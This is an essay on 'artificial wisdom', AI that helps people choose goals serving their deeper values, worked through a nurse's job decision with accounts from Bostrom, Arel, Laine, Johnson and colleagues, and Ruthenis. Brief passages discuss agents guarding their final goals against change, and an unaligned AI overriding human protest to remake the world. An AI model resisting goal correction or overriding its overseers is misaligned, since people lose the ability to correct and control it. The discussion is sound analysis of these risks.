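# Artificial wisdom: AI that helps people choose goals that serve their deeper values

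## What are terminal values, sub-goals and fixed objectives?

An AI system has artificial wisdom if it helps people choose their goals well, though some writers define the term more narrowly. The usual idea of a useful machine leaves out this kind of help, since a system can be very good at achieving whatever goal someone gives it without helping them decide first whether the goal is worth having. The vocabulary of artificial wisdom comes partly from ancient ethics and partly from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and terms from the two fields are not always easy to combine.

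Suppose a hospital offers a nurse a management post at better pay. The nurse cares a great deal about being present for the children at home and about doing skilled care at the bedside, but asks an AI system only how to maximise income. A good reply depends on how earning more, being there for the children and doing bedside work relate to one another.

### Ends and means

A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final end or final goal, is something a person values for its own sake. A sub-goal is a goal a person adopts because it serves a terminal value. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with a brother whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe the drug would kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her. His wish that she live does not depend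 on some further result in the same way. English blurs the distinction by using the word "want" for both.

Sub-goals depend on beliefs about the facts, so people drop them when they learn that the facts have changed. Someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate will stay home after hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the stock, even though their values haven't changed. Similarly, two people who disagree about a gun ban may both want less crime and differ only in what they think the ban would do. Some poor choices of goal can therefore be fixed just by correcting a factual mistake. If the nurse has forgotten that managers lose overtime pay, an adviser can point this out without discussing values.

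A terminal value need not override everything else, because a person can have several that conflict. If saving his sister somehow led to the destruction of the Earth, the nurse would withhold the penicillin because of another terminal value, but it would be odd to conclude that he had never valued her life for itself.

Whether people have a tidy set of such values is an open question. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI alignment research website the Alignment Forum, carried the caveat that human terminal values conflict and change, and that nobody knows whether they are clearly distinct from instrumental ones. The entry's own example, a student who studies merely for a professional qualification, gives "getting a job" as the terminal value. But hardly anyone wants a job purely for its own sake, and asking why the student wants one would lead to a further goal. Yudkowsky accepts that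 people don't automatically know their own values and have to work them out, with a fair chance of error. An adviser, human or machine, therefore can't just ask people to list their values.

### Causing an end and being part of it

A sub-goal can serve a terminal value by helping to bring about what is valued or by being part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example of each: flicking a switch causes a room to be lit, whereas playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds both relations in what Aristotle describes as "toward the end". Some things are causes, as when a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. Others count, just by existing, as partly or wholly realising the end, and a sub-goal of this kind is a constitutive sub-goal.

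Constitutive sub-goals resolve an apparent contradiction in Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he holds that the highest good is desirable for itself and never for the sake of another good, while all other goods are desirable for its sake. He thinks everyone will agree to call it *eudaimonia*, happiness or living well. But people surely value friendship for itself too, which seems to conflict with the claim that it is desirable for the sake of *eudaimonia*. Ackrill (1980) answers in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* that *eudaimonia* consists of activities that are ends in themselves. Friendship is for the sake of a good life because it is part of one, as a measure is part of a sonata.

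The practical difference is that a cause is replaceable. A blanket can replace the cloak, but nothing can replace the missing measure, because without it the whole piece has not been performed. The nurse's income is a causal sub-goal, so the same money from any other source would serve as well. Being present for the children is plausibly part of living well for this nurse. Even if the higher salary paid for an excellent childminder and the children were perfectly happy, the nurse would still not have been there.

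The same activity can be both a terminal value and a sub-goal. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing ends that are activities from ends that are products of an activity, as health is the product of medicine. A nurse's bedside care produces healthier patients and a salary, but the nurse also values the care for its own sake. Counting only the products would leave out the value of the care itself.

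Pursuing even a genuine sub-goal too far can defeat its purpose. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality borrows an example from the philosopher Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny needs both a loaf and a cake for a display. He has reason to bake a loaf, and a giant loaf would count as one, but baking it would use up the flour he needs for the cake. Similarly, someone might try to earn more to make their evenings easier, but end up spending those evenings working.

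### Utility functions and fixed objectives

Decision theorists represent what someone values with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Yudkowsky's sketch of an ideal decision-maker needs only four elements: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function over the outcomes, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In the penicillin case the outcomes are that the sister lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0). With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

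EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Maximising means picking the action with the highest expected utility, so the brother gives the penicillin.

In this simple model, the utility function contains the terminal values, and there are no sub-goals because actions lead directly to outcomes. Sub-goals appear once the model represents how one event leads to another, because a planner can then aim for an intermediate state that reliably produces the outcome. Yudkowsky treats this as only a shortcut in the calculation, which a planner should drop wherever the intermediate state would not lead to the outcome. For example, a driver who wants to be inside a car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would open the car.

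That account suits causes much better than constituents. Skilled care is part of the nurse's good life, not a step towards it, so better predictions of what leads to what cannot add it to a model that omits it. Whoever writes the utility function has to include skilled care in the description of the outcomes and give it weight.

A utility function could in principle cover everything a person cares about. The worry is about fixed objectives. A fixed objective is a utility function or target that someone sets in advance, and that the system maximises and has no means of questioning. "Maximise income" becomes a fixed objective when a system treats it as the whole task. Income is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the nurse hopes money will bring, and maximising a proxy hard causes characteristic failures of its own.

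### Why more intelligence is not enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we shouldn't count on a clever enough system to notice the problem and correct it. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". So a machine could have that skill to a superhuman degree and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

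Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally easy to build.

Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent mind might not come to see what is worth wanting, or might see it and not act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate, which would mean that seeing what is worth wanting is not enough to make the mind act, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever it came to believe. Or it might reason superbly about means but lack the faculty that grasps moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who plans his life normally except that he does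 not care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that it does not make the man unintelligent.

A critic could complain, with some reason, that Bostrom's thesis is true by definition, because he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at choosing means. But that definition also leaves good judgement about ends to a separate concept, wisdom, and a system can have intelligence without wisdom. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence need not share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolent concern for others, though he thinks people might be able to build one that does through deliberate effort.

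The thesis implies that what a system can work out about a person doesn't determine what it aims at. Predicting that the nurse will regret the new job takes intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but a system with income as its final goal could accurately predict the regret and still recommend the job. It would also have little reason to welcome doubts about that goal. Bostrom argues that agents routinely revise their sub-goals as they learn, but usually have reason to protect their final goals from change, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones.

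### Practical wisdom

The older name for good judgement about ends is practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes his definition of the practically wise person as someone who deliberates well about "what sorts of thing conduce to the good life in general", and not only about health or strength. Aristotle thought the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras lacked this kind of wisdom because, although they knew remarkable and difficult things, they did not seek human goods.

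*Wisdom* (Grimm, 2014) is the most useful modern account for thinking about advice, because it divides knowing how to live well into three kinds of knowledge and argues that a wise person needs all of them.

One is knowledge of what is good or important for well-being, including how much each thing matters relative to the others. Grimm imagines someone who thinks losing their job would be among the worst things that could happen. When it happens, they find that life goes on and that losing friends, health or integrity would have been far worse.

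Another is knowledge of where one stands in relation to those goods. Without it, a person can have the right priorities and still be a fool. Smith rightly believes that a loving marriage is important to his well-being, but he wrongly believes that he has one, so he does nothing about the selfishness that has been damaging it for years.

The last is knowledge of a strategy for reaching these goods. The Stoics, for instance, prized contentment and taught people to reach it by giving up desires for things beyond their control. Someone who could name the goods and saw that they were far off, but didn't know how to get closer, could give little useful advice.

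In *Wisdom*, Tsai divides this list into goals and means, and counts knowledge of one's standing among the means because it helps in finding the best route to a goal. That seems to understate its importance a little, since Smith's mistake stops him from looking for a route at all.

Grimm deliberately leaves open what well-being consists in, so an AI adviser can serve people with very different values by filling the gap with each person's own deeper values. But doing so changes his theory, which requires knowledge, and therefore true beliefs, about what matters. On his view, people with false beliefs about what matters are not wise, however sincerely they hold them. An adviser that works from the nurse's own values has a more modest aim than telling the nurse the truth about how to live.

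It may also be more modest in another way. Some philosophers hold that wise people must actually live well. Dennis Whitcomb disagrees. In an argument described in the encyclopedia's 2026 entry on wisdom, he imagines a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but has no ambition to do it. Whitcomb would take the man's advice to heart and call him wise. Even those who would not call him wise can accept that his advice might be good. By the same reasoning, a machine that has no life of its own to live well might still be a good adviser.

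Grimm also suggests that people need wisdom when they are unsure what is important or how to achieve it, and that they need it less the more a formula can settle the question. This is why it sounds odd to call someone wise at arithmetic. Comparing two salaries is close to arithmetic, but deciding how much a salary should count takes more wisdom.

### What each system would do for the nurse

An obedient maximiser would treat income as the fixed objective. It would compare the posts within the nurse's reach, recommend the management job if that paid best, polish the application and coach the nurse through the salary negotiation. It would then look for further income, such as weekend agency work or a move to a city where hospitals pay more, because there is nearly always more to earn. It would consider the children only as a limit on the hours the nurse can work, and it would ignore bedside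 care unless it affected pay. Throughout, the system would be working correctly and doing what the nurse asked.

A wise adviser would first ask what the money is for. If it is for a particular debt, the nurse may be able to deal with it without changing jobs. The adviser would also ask what the nurse would miss about the present work, whether the new post includes any time with patients, what the hours are, and who takes calls at night. It would ask how many of the children's evenings the nurse misses now, since on rotating shifts that may already be more than the nurse realizes. Finally, it would ask whether the nurse could try the new post for a while and still be able to go back.

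Tsai quotes Robert Nozick's list of what wise people know, which includes knowing when certain goals are "sufficiently achieved". Someone pursuing income can therefore also ask how much would be enough, a question that is irrelevant to a maximiser.

The nurse might still take the job. Regular daytime hours could mean more evenings at home, and the hospital might agree to some clinical work alongside the management. Or, while answering, the nurse might discover an interest in running a ward that hadn't come up because nobody had asked.

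## What do people mean by artificial wisdom?

The adviser that asks the nurse what the money is for has artificial wisdom in the broad sense, but writers often use the term to mean something else. Some mean a machine with the character of a wise person. Others mean sound reasoning, which a machine could apply to any goal, including a foolish one. A system could be wise in either sense without ever asking about the children.

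The term is fairly recent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it in 2008. *The Quest for Artificial Wisdom* (2013), by the philosopher David Casacuberta, called for AI research to join the scientific study of meditation and other contemplative states. Tae Wan Kim and Santiago Mejia (2019) took Socrates as their model and argued that a wise machine must recognise its own ignorance. In 2020 the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste and colleagues proposed artificial wisdom as an aim for technology, and Tsai published a philosophical framework for deciding whether a machine could have it.

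### A machine with a wise person's traits

Jeste and colleagues want machines to reproduce distinctively human traits as closely as possible. These traits, drawn from definitions of human wisdom, include emotional control, self-reflection, and behaviour that helps others, such as empathy and compassion. They also include the ability to act decisively while accepting uncertainty and other people's perspectives, and to give good advice about social life.

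They do not expect the machine to have an inner life, and they report general agreement that only humans can have consciousness, autonomy, will and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A machine could therefore imitate empathy only in its behavior, for example by responding to a frightened person as a kind friend would. But excluding theory of mind is awkward, because an adviser needs at least a working model of what someone believes and wants to respond well.

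This kind of machine would attend to the nurse as well as the question. If the nurse wrote at the end of a week of night shifts, it might suggest sleeping before deciding. It would acknowledge how hard it is to weigh pay against family, and encourage the nurse to reflect. All this could help, but a kind system can still give bad advice. It might sympathise warmly and then coach the nurse for the interview. Self-reflection and good social advice are relevant to choosing goals, but a list of traits doesn't provide a standard for telling a good goal from a bad one.

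Traits are also hard to test for. In a reply published the same year, the psychologist Howard Nusbaum observed that existing tests check the result a computer system reaches, not the thinking that led to it. A machine could pass such tests just by learning what wise people tend to say.

### Choosing good goals

Much of the recent writing on artificial wisdom comes from a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The competition attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges gave four main prizes of $3,000 to $7,000 and ten runner-up prizes of $500.

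The competition defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". One entrant, Delaney, complains in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* that this definition brings to mind generals and logistics experts, who reason carefully towards an objective they already have. Delaney would define wisdom as the ability to form good views on important topics by intuition.

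Another entrant, Jordan Arel, kept the organisers' definition but tied it to goals. Arel defines wisdom as having good goals, both terminal goals and sub-goals. On this view, an AI system has artificial wisdom if it substantially increases wisdom in the world, either by making people wiser or by acting wisely itself. Systems can have more or less of it, and some may have a negative amount. Arel's account is the one most directly concerned with what a person should aim at.

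His standard for a good terminal goal is very high. Such a goal includes everything the person wants and nothing they don't, and they can achieve it without excessive risk. It strikes the best balance among all the important kinds of value and accounts for what they would have to give up. Achieving it leaves them and everyone else about as glad as they could be.

A good sub-goal contributes as much as possible to the terminal goal. It is also good or neutral in itself, or at least not unacceptably bad, which rules out most plans that involve breaking laws or moral prohibitions. It fits well with the person's other sub-goals and adds no needless risk or harm.

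Arel argues that having good goals in this sense is the same as avoiding large-scale errors, provided that "errors" includes what people fail to do as well as what they do. Forgetting something one really wanted would be an error of omission, and choosing a sub-goal that wrecks the terminal goal would be an error of commission. The equivalence follows fairly directly from the criteria, which already rule out each error one by one. The criteria also describe a good goal without explaining how to find one, and probably no one has ever had a goal that met them all.

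Arel's criteria still work well as a checklist. "Maximise income" fails as a terminal goal for the nurse because it leaves out the children and the patients, and because the nurse could never finish achieving it. As a sub-goal it might contribute something, but it fits badly with the nurse's other sub-goals if earning the extra money takes too many evenings. An adviser built on Arel's account would therefore tell the nurse that the request needed changing. Since the criteria include everyone else's gladness, it might also ask how the move would affect the family and the ward.

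Arel compares a very powerful AI to a genie who grants three wishes. A sensible person might use one wish to find out what to wish for with the other two. The genie also has to do what the person means. The effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend is called alignment. Arel describes four scenarios, in which the AI has alignment, wisdom, both or neither.

An AI with neither alignment nor wisdom pursues some pointless goal and destroys everything in its way. If the AI is only aligned, people control it but may use it to build a dystopia, or a future far worse than they could have had, unless they are wise enough themselves. An AI that is wise but not aligned might help people gradually reach its own level of understanding, or it might immediately remake the universe into whatever it had concluded was morally best, even if people protested. If the AI is both aligned and wise,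 people have a wise adviser and keep the final say.

The system that sends the nurse to the management post is a small example of alignment without wisdom, since it does just what the nurse asked. Arel concludes that artificial wisdom would help whether or not AI is aligned, unless work on it drew too much talent away from alignment research.

That conclusion is easier to accept for aligned systems. If wisdom means having good goals, a wise AI aims at something good by definition. But a system that overrode the nurse for the nurse's own good would not help anyone choose. Arel is uneasy about this case as well, and would prefer a system that gently nudges people. He also worries that a system that only seemed wise could make people less careful than they would be without it.

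### Reusing the lessons of experience

Rudolf Laine won the competition's top prize for a set of essays with a quite different idea of wisdom. Laine distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimisation is searching through the options at the moment of decision. Amortised optimisation is doing the work in advance, by distilling many past cases into something that gives answers cheaply later on. In a simplified version of Laine's notation:

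Direct: f(x) = the action y in A that has the highest R(x, y)

Amortised: f(x) = g(x, φ)

Here x is the situation, A is the set of available actions, and R estimates how good each action would be. In the amortised formula, φ is what the decision-maker has retained from past cases, and g uses φ to turn the situation into an answer. A chess program that works through possible continuations optimises directly, while one that recognises a strong move from patterns in earlier games uses amortised optimisation.

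Laine argues that a lot of wisdom is amortised, meaning that people reuse solutions worked out by others before them. The Fuegians of South America, for example, make an arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools and six materials. No single person invented the method or could have. Each generation learned it from the last and passed it on with small improvements. Laine thinks a wise person is good at using inherited solutions like this to produce new ones.

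Experience matters most for large decisions, because the number of possible plans grows so fast with each added step that nobody can search through them all. A planner has to rely on past cases to know which plans to ignore. But lessons from past cases go out of date, so Laine thinks they count for less when the world is changing quickly.

An adviser of this kind would start with what happened to other nurses who moved into management. It might draw on how many went back to the wards, what they missed, and which conditions they wished they had negotiated. It could give this advice at once, as an experienced colleague would. An adviser that relied on direct optimisation would instead try to predict this nurse's next ten years under each option. The two could easily give different advice, for instance if the hospital had recently redesigned its management posts so that managers kept some patients.

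In comments published by AI Impacts, David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, doubted that the link with wisdom is very deep. He argued that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise, because some ideas survive by being good at spreading, whether or not they benefit anyone. In his view, the wisest use of tradition includes knowing why it deserves trust in the case at hand. Laine had already accepted that amortised optimisation doesn't guarantee wisdom.

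Laine anticipates this objection with the example of manioc, a root that slowly poisons people unless they prepare it by a laborious traditional method. Someone who tried a quicker recipe and felt fine might fall ill 20 years later without learning why. People who follow the tradition can't explain it, but they have good evidence that following traditions tends to work. This is a fair defence of the manioc eaters, but a weaker one of an AI adviser that asks the nurse to trust lessons from other people's lives, because the nurse would need to know whether those people cared about the same things.

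Laine's account is about good reasoning, not the choice of goals. He explicitly excludes wisdom as the ability to live a fulfilling life, and says a wise person need not be morally good. The nurse can learn from stored experience that most managers regret leaving the bedside, but must still decide whether that regret should matter more than the money.

His remarks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now mostly out of date. In 2024 he described them as products of amortised optimisation that did little computation when answering. On rumoured figures, the computing used to train GPT-4 could have generated about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Models now reason at length before they answer, so they combine stored patterns with a good deal of direct search.

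### Knowing the limits of one's own thinking

Manley demands that people know when to trust a rule, which requires metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) treats metacognition as one of two main components of practical wisdom, along with breadth of knowledge, understanding and skill. A professor who knows one field deeply and pontificates about others lacks that breadth and doesn't realize it.

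Karlan and Allen are interested in the wisdom of the people who design, program, sell and use machines. They begin with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee supervising the car had mostly been looking at her phone, because the car had been driving well. Karlan and Allen see this partly as a failure of practical wisdom in the design, since anyone could have foreseen that a supervisor would grow bored and complacent after hours without trouble.

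On this view, the nurse needs some wisdom before consulting the machine, such as knowing that a tool for comparing salaries may account for nothing else. The designers should expect people to ask about money when they are worried about something else. The marketing department shouldn't promise "the right career decision", because this encourages people to hand over their judgement. Karlan and Allen focus on making better decisions with algorithms, and they take no position on how much moral content wisdom must have. Their account is therefore mainly about reasoning, but it has the merit that it does not rely on the machine for all the wisdom.

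The fullest account of metacognition in machines is *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues. Their co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who studies wise reasoning. The paper defines wisdom by its function, which is to cope with intractable problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. Solving a hard integral, for example, does not require wisdom.

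In a preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues defined seven ways a problem can be intractable. The nurse's decision could plausibly involve all of them.

| Type of problem | What makes it intractable | How it might arise for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Conflicting values have no common scale | Evenings with the children have no exchange rate with skilled care of patients |
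| Transformative | The outcome changes the person's preferences | A year as a manager might make bedside work matter less |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list every outcome or give the outcomes non-arbitrary probabilities | The job may change in ways that nobody has thought of |
| Chaotic | The result depends heavily on small differences at the start | One early quarrel could sour the whole post |
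| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Pay scales and staffing rules may not stay as they are |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | The nurse has never managed anyone |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing | There are too many combinations of shifts, childcare and later career moves to compare |

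Incommensurable and transformative problems make it unclear what to aim at, so this account does cover the choice of goals. The other five types make it hard to predict or calculate what will happen, even for someone whose goals are clear. Some of them also limit the usefulness of the stored lessons Laine describes, which are least reliable when conditions keep changing or the situation is new.

People cope with these problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers to the problem. They include heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships"; narratives, in which people use causes and analogies to imagine how events would unfold; and formal procedures, such as a risk score. People have many such strategies, and they often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice.

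Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. Johnson and colleagues describe six of them:

- intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and doesn't know
- scenario flexibility, or considering different ways in which events could go
- context adaptability, or noticing what makes this situation like or unlike others
- epistemic deference, or willingness to defer to people who know more
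- perspective seeking, or finding out how others see the matter
- viewpoint balancing, or recognising and reconciling conflicting interests

These strategies contribute to three regulating processes. Input seeking obtains the information that an object-level strategy needs. Conflict resolution chooses between strategies when they conflict. Outcome monitoring checks whether the answer is sensible. In one of the article's examples, a leading cardiologist realises that a junior colleague knows a patient's history better than she does. She asks for his view, considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes his view less relevant, and then adopts it.

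An adviser designed this way would admit it did not know how the nurse would take to managing people, and would suggest talking to someone who had made the move. It would ask about the hours before recommending anything. If "take the better-paid job while it's on offer" conflicted with "don't give up work you love", it would look for features of this case that favoured one rule over the other. If its plan for maximising income had the nurse working every weekend, it would treat that as a sign something had gone wrong.

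Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems the right strategies rather than the "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and today's values may turn out to be mistaken. But strategies aren't enough without some values. In another of their examples, Willa advises her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship, but she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. This check works only because she already thinks exploitation is wrong. Similarly, an adviser would see a plan that fills every weekend with work as a mistake only if it knew that the nurse values time at home.

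They also hope that wise machines would care about the common good, because people with wise metacognition tend to. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason for caution. A correlation between good reasoning and good motives in humans may not hold in machines, which are built and trained quite differently. For the medium term, at least, they expect AI to support human wisdom rather than replace it.

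### How one might measure it

Existing tests of metacognition mostly check whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Johnson and colleagues consider these tests well developed but too narrow for everyday problems. A test of wisdom would need scenarios detailed enough to resemble real situations, and would need to assess the reasoning as well as the answer. A test that scored only the answer would give equal ratings to two systems that both advise the nurse to turn down the job, even if one asked careful questions first and the other always tells parents to put family first.

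One proposal for testing wisdom in AI starts from tasks psychologists already use with people. A participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Human raters then score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. For AI systems, the scenarios would have to be new, since the published ones are probably in the training data. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with those of human raters. Some scenarios should also concern the system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

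This would improve on checking answers alone, but it relies on what the system writes about its reasoning. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations do not always match the process that produced the answer. A model could learn to write humble, balanced reflections without being guided by them. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test given in advance can settle the matter. They conclude that people should introduce such systems into the real world slowly.

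### Wisdom in the service of a bad command

Ruthenis's essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which took second prize in the 2024 competition, gives a more compact account of thinking about one's own thinking. It starts with everyday cases, such as someone with an early appointment who is reading at one in the morning and decides that one more chapter will do no harm. The reasoning seems fine each time, and they are still reading at 6:40. In the same position a week later, a wise person remembers where that argument led and goes to bed, while a merely clever person repeats it.

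Ruthenis describes wisdom as a set of rules for predicting how one's other rules will turn out. A person first forms a plan that looks good by their ordinary standards. They then ask what sort of plan it is and what usually happens when they or other people follow plans of that sort. Ruthenis writes this as (Y → X) → Y. The part in brackets is ordinary planning, which works back from a desired outcome Y to the actions X that should cause it. The outer arrow represents wisdom, which is predicting the outcome that this way of planning actually produces.

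Manley prefers Ruthenis's account to Laine's in some respects, because it helps explain why not every stored habit is wise. It also allows that someone could work out a wise rule by thought alone, without long experience. But Manley thinks Ruthenis describes one thing wise people characteristically do rather than wisdom as a whole. Two other judges, Linh Chi Nguyen and Bradford Saad, urged people to read the essay critically, and Nguyen found many of its claims stated more than argued for.

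If the nurse had previously taken on extra shifts "just until the summer" and was still working them two years later, an adviser of this kind would bring that up and point out that the nurse's past arguments for earning a little more seemed reasonable at the time but often turned out to be wrong.

Ruthenis also recognizes what such wisdom leaves out. He imagines a highly capable AI that acts on the surface meaning of commands, and whose operator tells it to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary. It would interpret and carry out the command wisely, but it would not question whether the command itself was wise unless its designers had specifically built it to. If it worked for the nurse, it might foresee exhaustion and schedule enough rest to sustain the income for 30 years without considering what the money was for.

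Anyone building an AI that questions commands must decide how far it should go. Ruthenis lists several things an AI could do when someone tells it to solve world hunger. It could carry out the plan exactly as the person pictured it, or point out problems they would have noticed with more thought. It could teach them better ways of examining their own values. At the extreme, it could insist that they were too confused to make such a decision until it had taught them new concepts. Similarly, an AI helping the nurse could polish the job application, ask about the children, or refuse to discuss the salary until the nurse had thought harder about life.

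## Can a machine deliberate about final goals?

To advise the nurse well, a machine would have to help with the question of what is worth wanting, and some philosophers doubt that a machine could reason about that at all. In his 2020 paper on artificial wisdom, Tsai condenses the doubt into a short argument, which he sets out in order to answer it:

1. An agent is genuinely wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it works in.
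2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about the final goal of its domain.
3. So an intelligent agent cannot be genuinely wise.
4. An artificial wisdom system is, at its core, an intelligent agent.
5. So an artificial wisdom system cannot be genuinely wise.

The final goal of a domain is what people in it are ultimately trying to achieve. In chess it is winning, in medicine it is health, and in life as a whole it is living well.

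The argument works only if "intelligent agent" means the same thing throughout. It has to mean an agent whose only ability is intelligence, understood as skill at finding means, because humans are intelligent too and at least some of them deliberate about their ends. On that definition, line 2 is close to true by definition, but line 4 is doubtful, because a system with intelligence at its core might have other abilities as well. Defending the conclusion therefore requires a separate reason to think that a machine could never have them.

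### Do wise people deliberate about their ends?

Aristotle is hard to cite in support of the claim that people deliberate about their final goals. He writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aristotle also writes that virtue makes the goal correct, while practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it correct. Scholars still disagree about whether he gave practical wisdom any part in determining ends.

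The claim also seems too strong if it means that wise people must be able to question and replace their final goals. A grandmother might never have asked herself whether family matters and still be the person her relatives consult when they can't tell whether loyalty to a brother means lending him money again or refusing. If she is nearly always right, it would be odd to deny that she is wise. But she does reason about an end in one sense, since she works out what loyalty consists in. If that counts as deliberating about a final goal, the claim is much more plausible, and it fits Grimm's view that wisdom includes knowing what matters.

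Tsai has met a similar problem in his work on human wisdom. His book *Wisdom* argues that wisdom is expertise in living well. Critics object that wise people can and should deliberate about the end they pursue, whereas experts in ordinary skills can't, or at least needn't. A chess player can be superb without asking how chess fits into a good life. Tsai calls this the Deliberation Objection and answers that experts can and should deliberate about their ends too. Medicine probably supports his answer better than chess does. A doctor treating a dying patient has to decide whether serving the patient's health now means a longer life or a more comfortable one.

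If Tsai is right about experts, expertise does not confine an agent to goals set by someone else. If the same is true of machines, we would reject line 2. But a human doctor can draw on a lifetime of experience when asking what health is, and a machine with the same medical skill might have no such experience. Stichter (2023), who also connects wisdom with skill, suggests that wisdom may be the product of several related skills, and draws on psychological research into both setting goals and striving to achieve them. A machine could plausibly be skilled at pursuing goals but not at setting them.

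### Deliberation as specification

People usually justify a goal by pointing to a further goal it serves. A final end serves no further goal, so it is hard to see at first how anyone could reason about one. Specificationism is the view that people deliberate about a final end by settling what would count as achieving it.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued in the early 1960s, against the usual reading of Aristotle, that people deliberate about ends. In Wiggins's later and best-known version of the idea, someone who wants a satisfying career or an enjoyable holiday starts with only a vague description of what they want. Their main difficulty is finding one that is specific enough to act on and still captures what they cared about. Only then can they look for means, and if the means prove impractical, they may have to specify the end differently.

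Henry Richardson made the idea more exact in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, a definite goal specifies a vaguer one if anything that satisfies it also satisfies the vaguer goal, and if the details it adds, such as when, how or for whom, are relevant to the vaguer goal. Richardson thinks people should prefer the specifications that make their aims fit together best.

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, give "being a good father" as an example of an activity in which people have to clarify over time what success would be. With locking a door, by contrast, anyone can say in advance what success is. The nurse's wish to be a good parent is like the fatherhood example, so the nurse could learn everything about the two jobs' hours, pay and childcare costs and still not know which job served it better.

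Suppose the nurse begins by saying that a good parent is at home every evening. This fails Richardson's test, because a parent could be at home every evening but spend the whole time on the phone. So the nurse tries again and says that a good parent has dinner with the children every evening and listens to them.

The next step is to try this out on particular cases. Swartwood's *Practice for Wisdom* illustrates this method with Mohandas Gandhi. When a maimed calf lay in agony at his ashram, a religious community, Gandhi had it put down painlessly. He and his critics all valued *ahimsa*, or nonviolence, but they disagreed about what it required in this case. One critic held that nobody has a right to take life. Gandhi replied that this would forbid using disinfectants or killing a man who was running amok with a sword. Another critic thought it better to benefit from killing done by others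 than to kill directly. Gandhi pointed out that on this principle a believer in nonviolence would have to give up farming but could still eat what farmers grew.

He then looked for a principle that gave the right answer in the clear cases and could guide him in a harder one, whether to harm the monkeys threatening the ashram's fruit trees. In Swartwood's reconstruction, the principle is that killing or causing pain is right if a person does it selflessly and must do it to sustain their own body or protect those in their care. This allows the community to harm the monkeys only if it needs the fruit to live and has tried every harmless way of keeping them away from the trees.

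The nurse can do the same. A colleague on rotating shifts misses three dinners a week, but she has never missed a school play, and her children ring her whenever something goes wrong. The nurse is sure that this colleague is a good parent, so "every evening" must be too strict. The colleague seems to be a good parent because her children can count on her. The nurse's third attempt is that a good parent is there when the children are counting on it, and is reachable the rest of the time.

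The number of free evenings now matters less than whether the family knows about them in advance. The ward publishes a new rota each month, so the children can't rely on any particular evening. The management post ends at six on weekdays, but the manager is on call one week in four. If the hospital won't change that, the nurse has to go back to the goal of being a good parent, as Wiggins says, and ask whether a good parent could be unreliable one week in four if the children had a grandfather they were happy to call instead.

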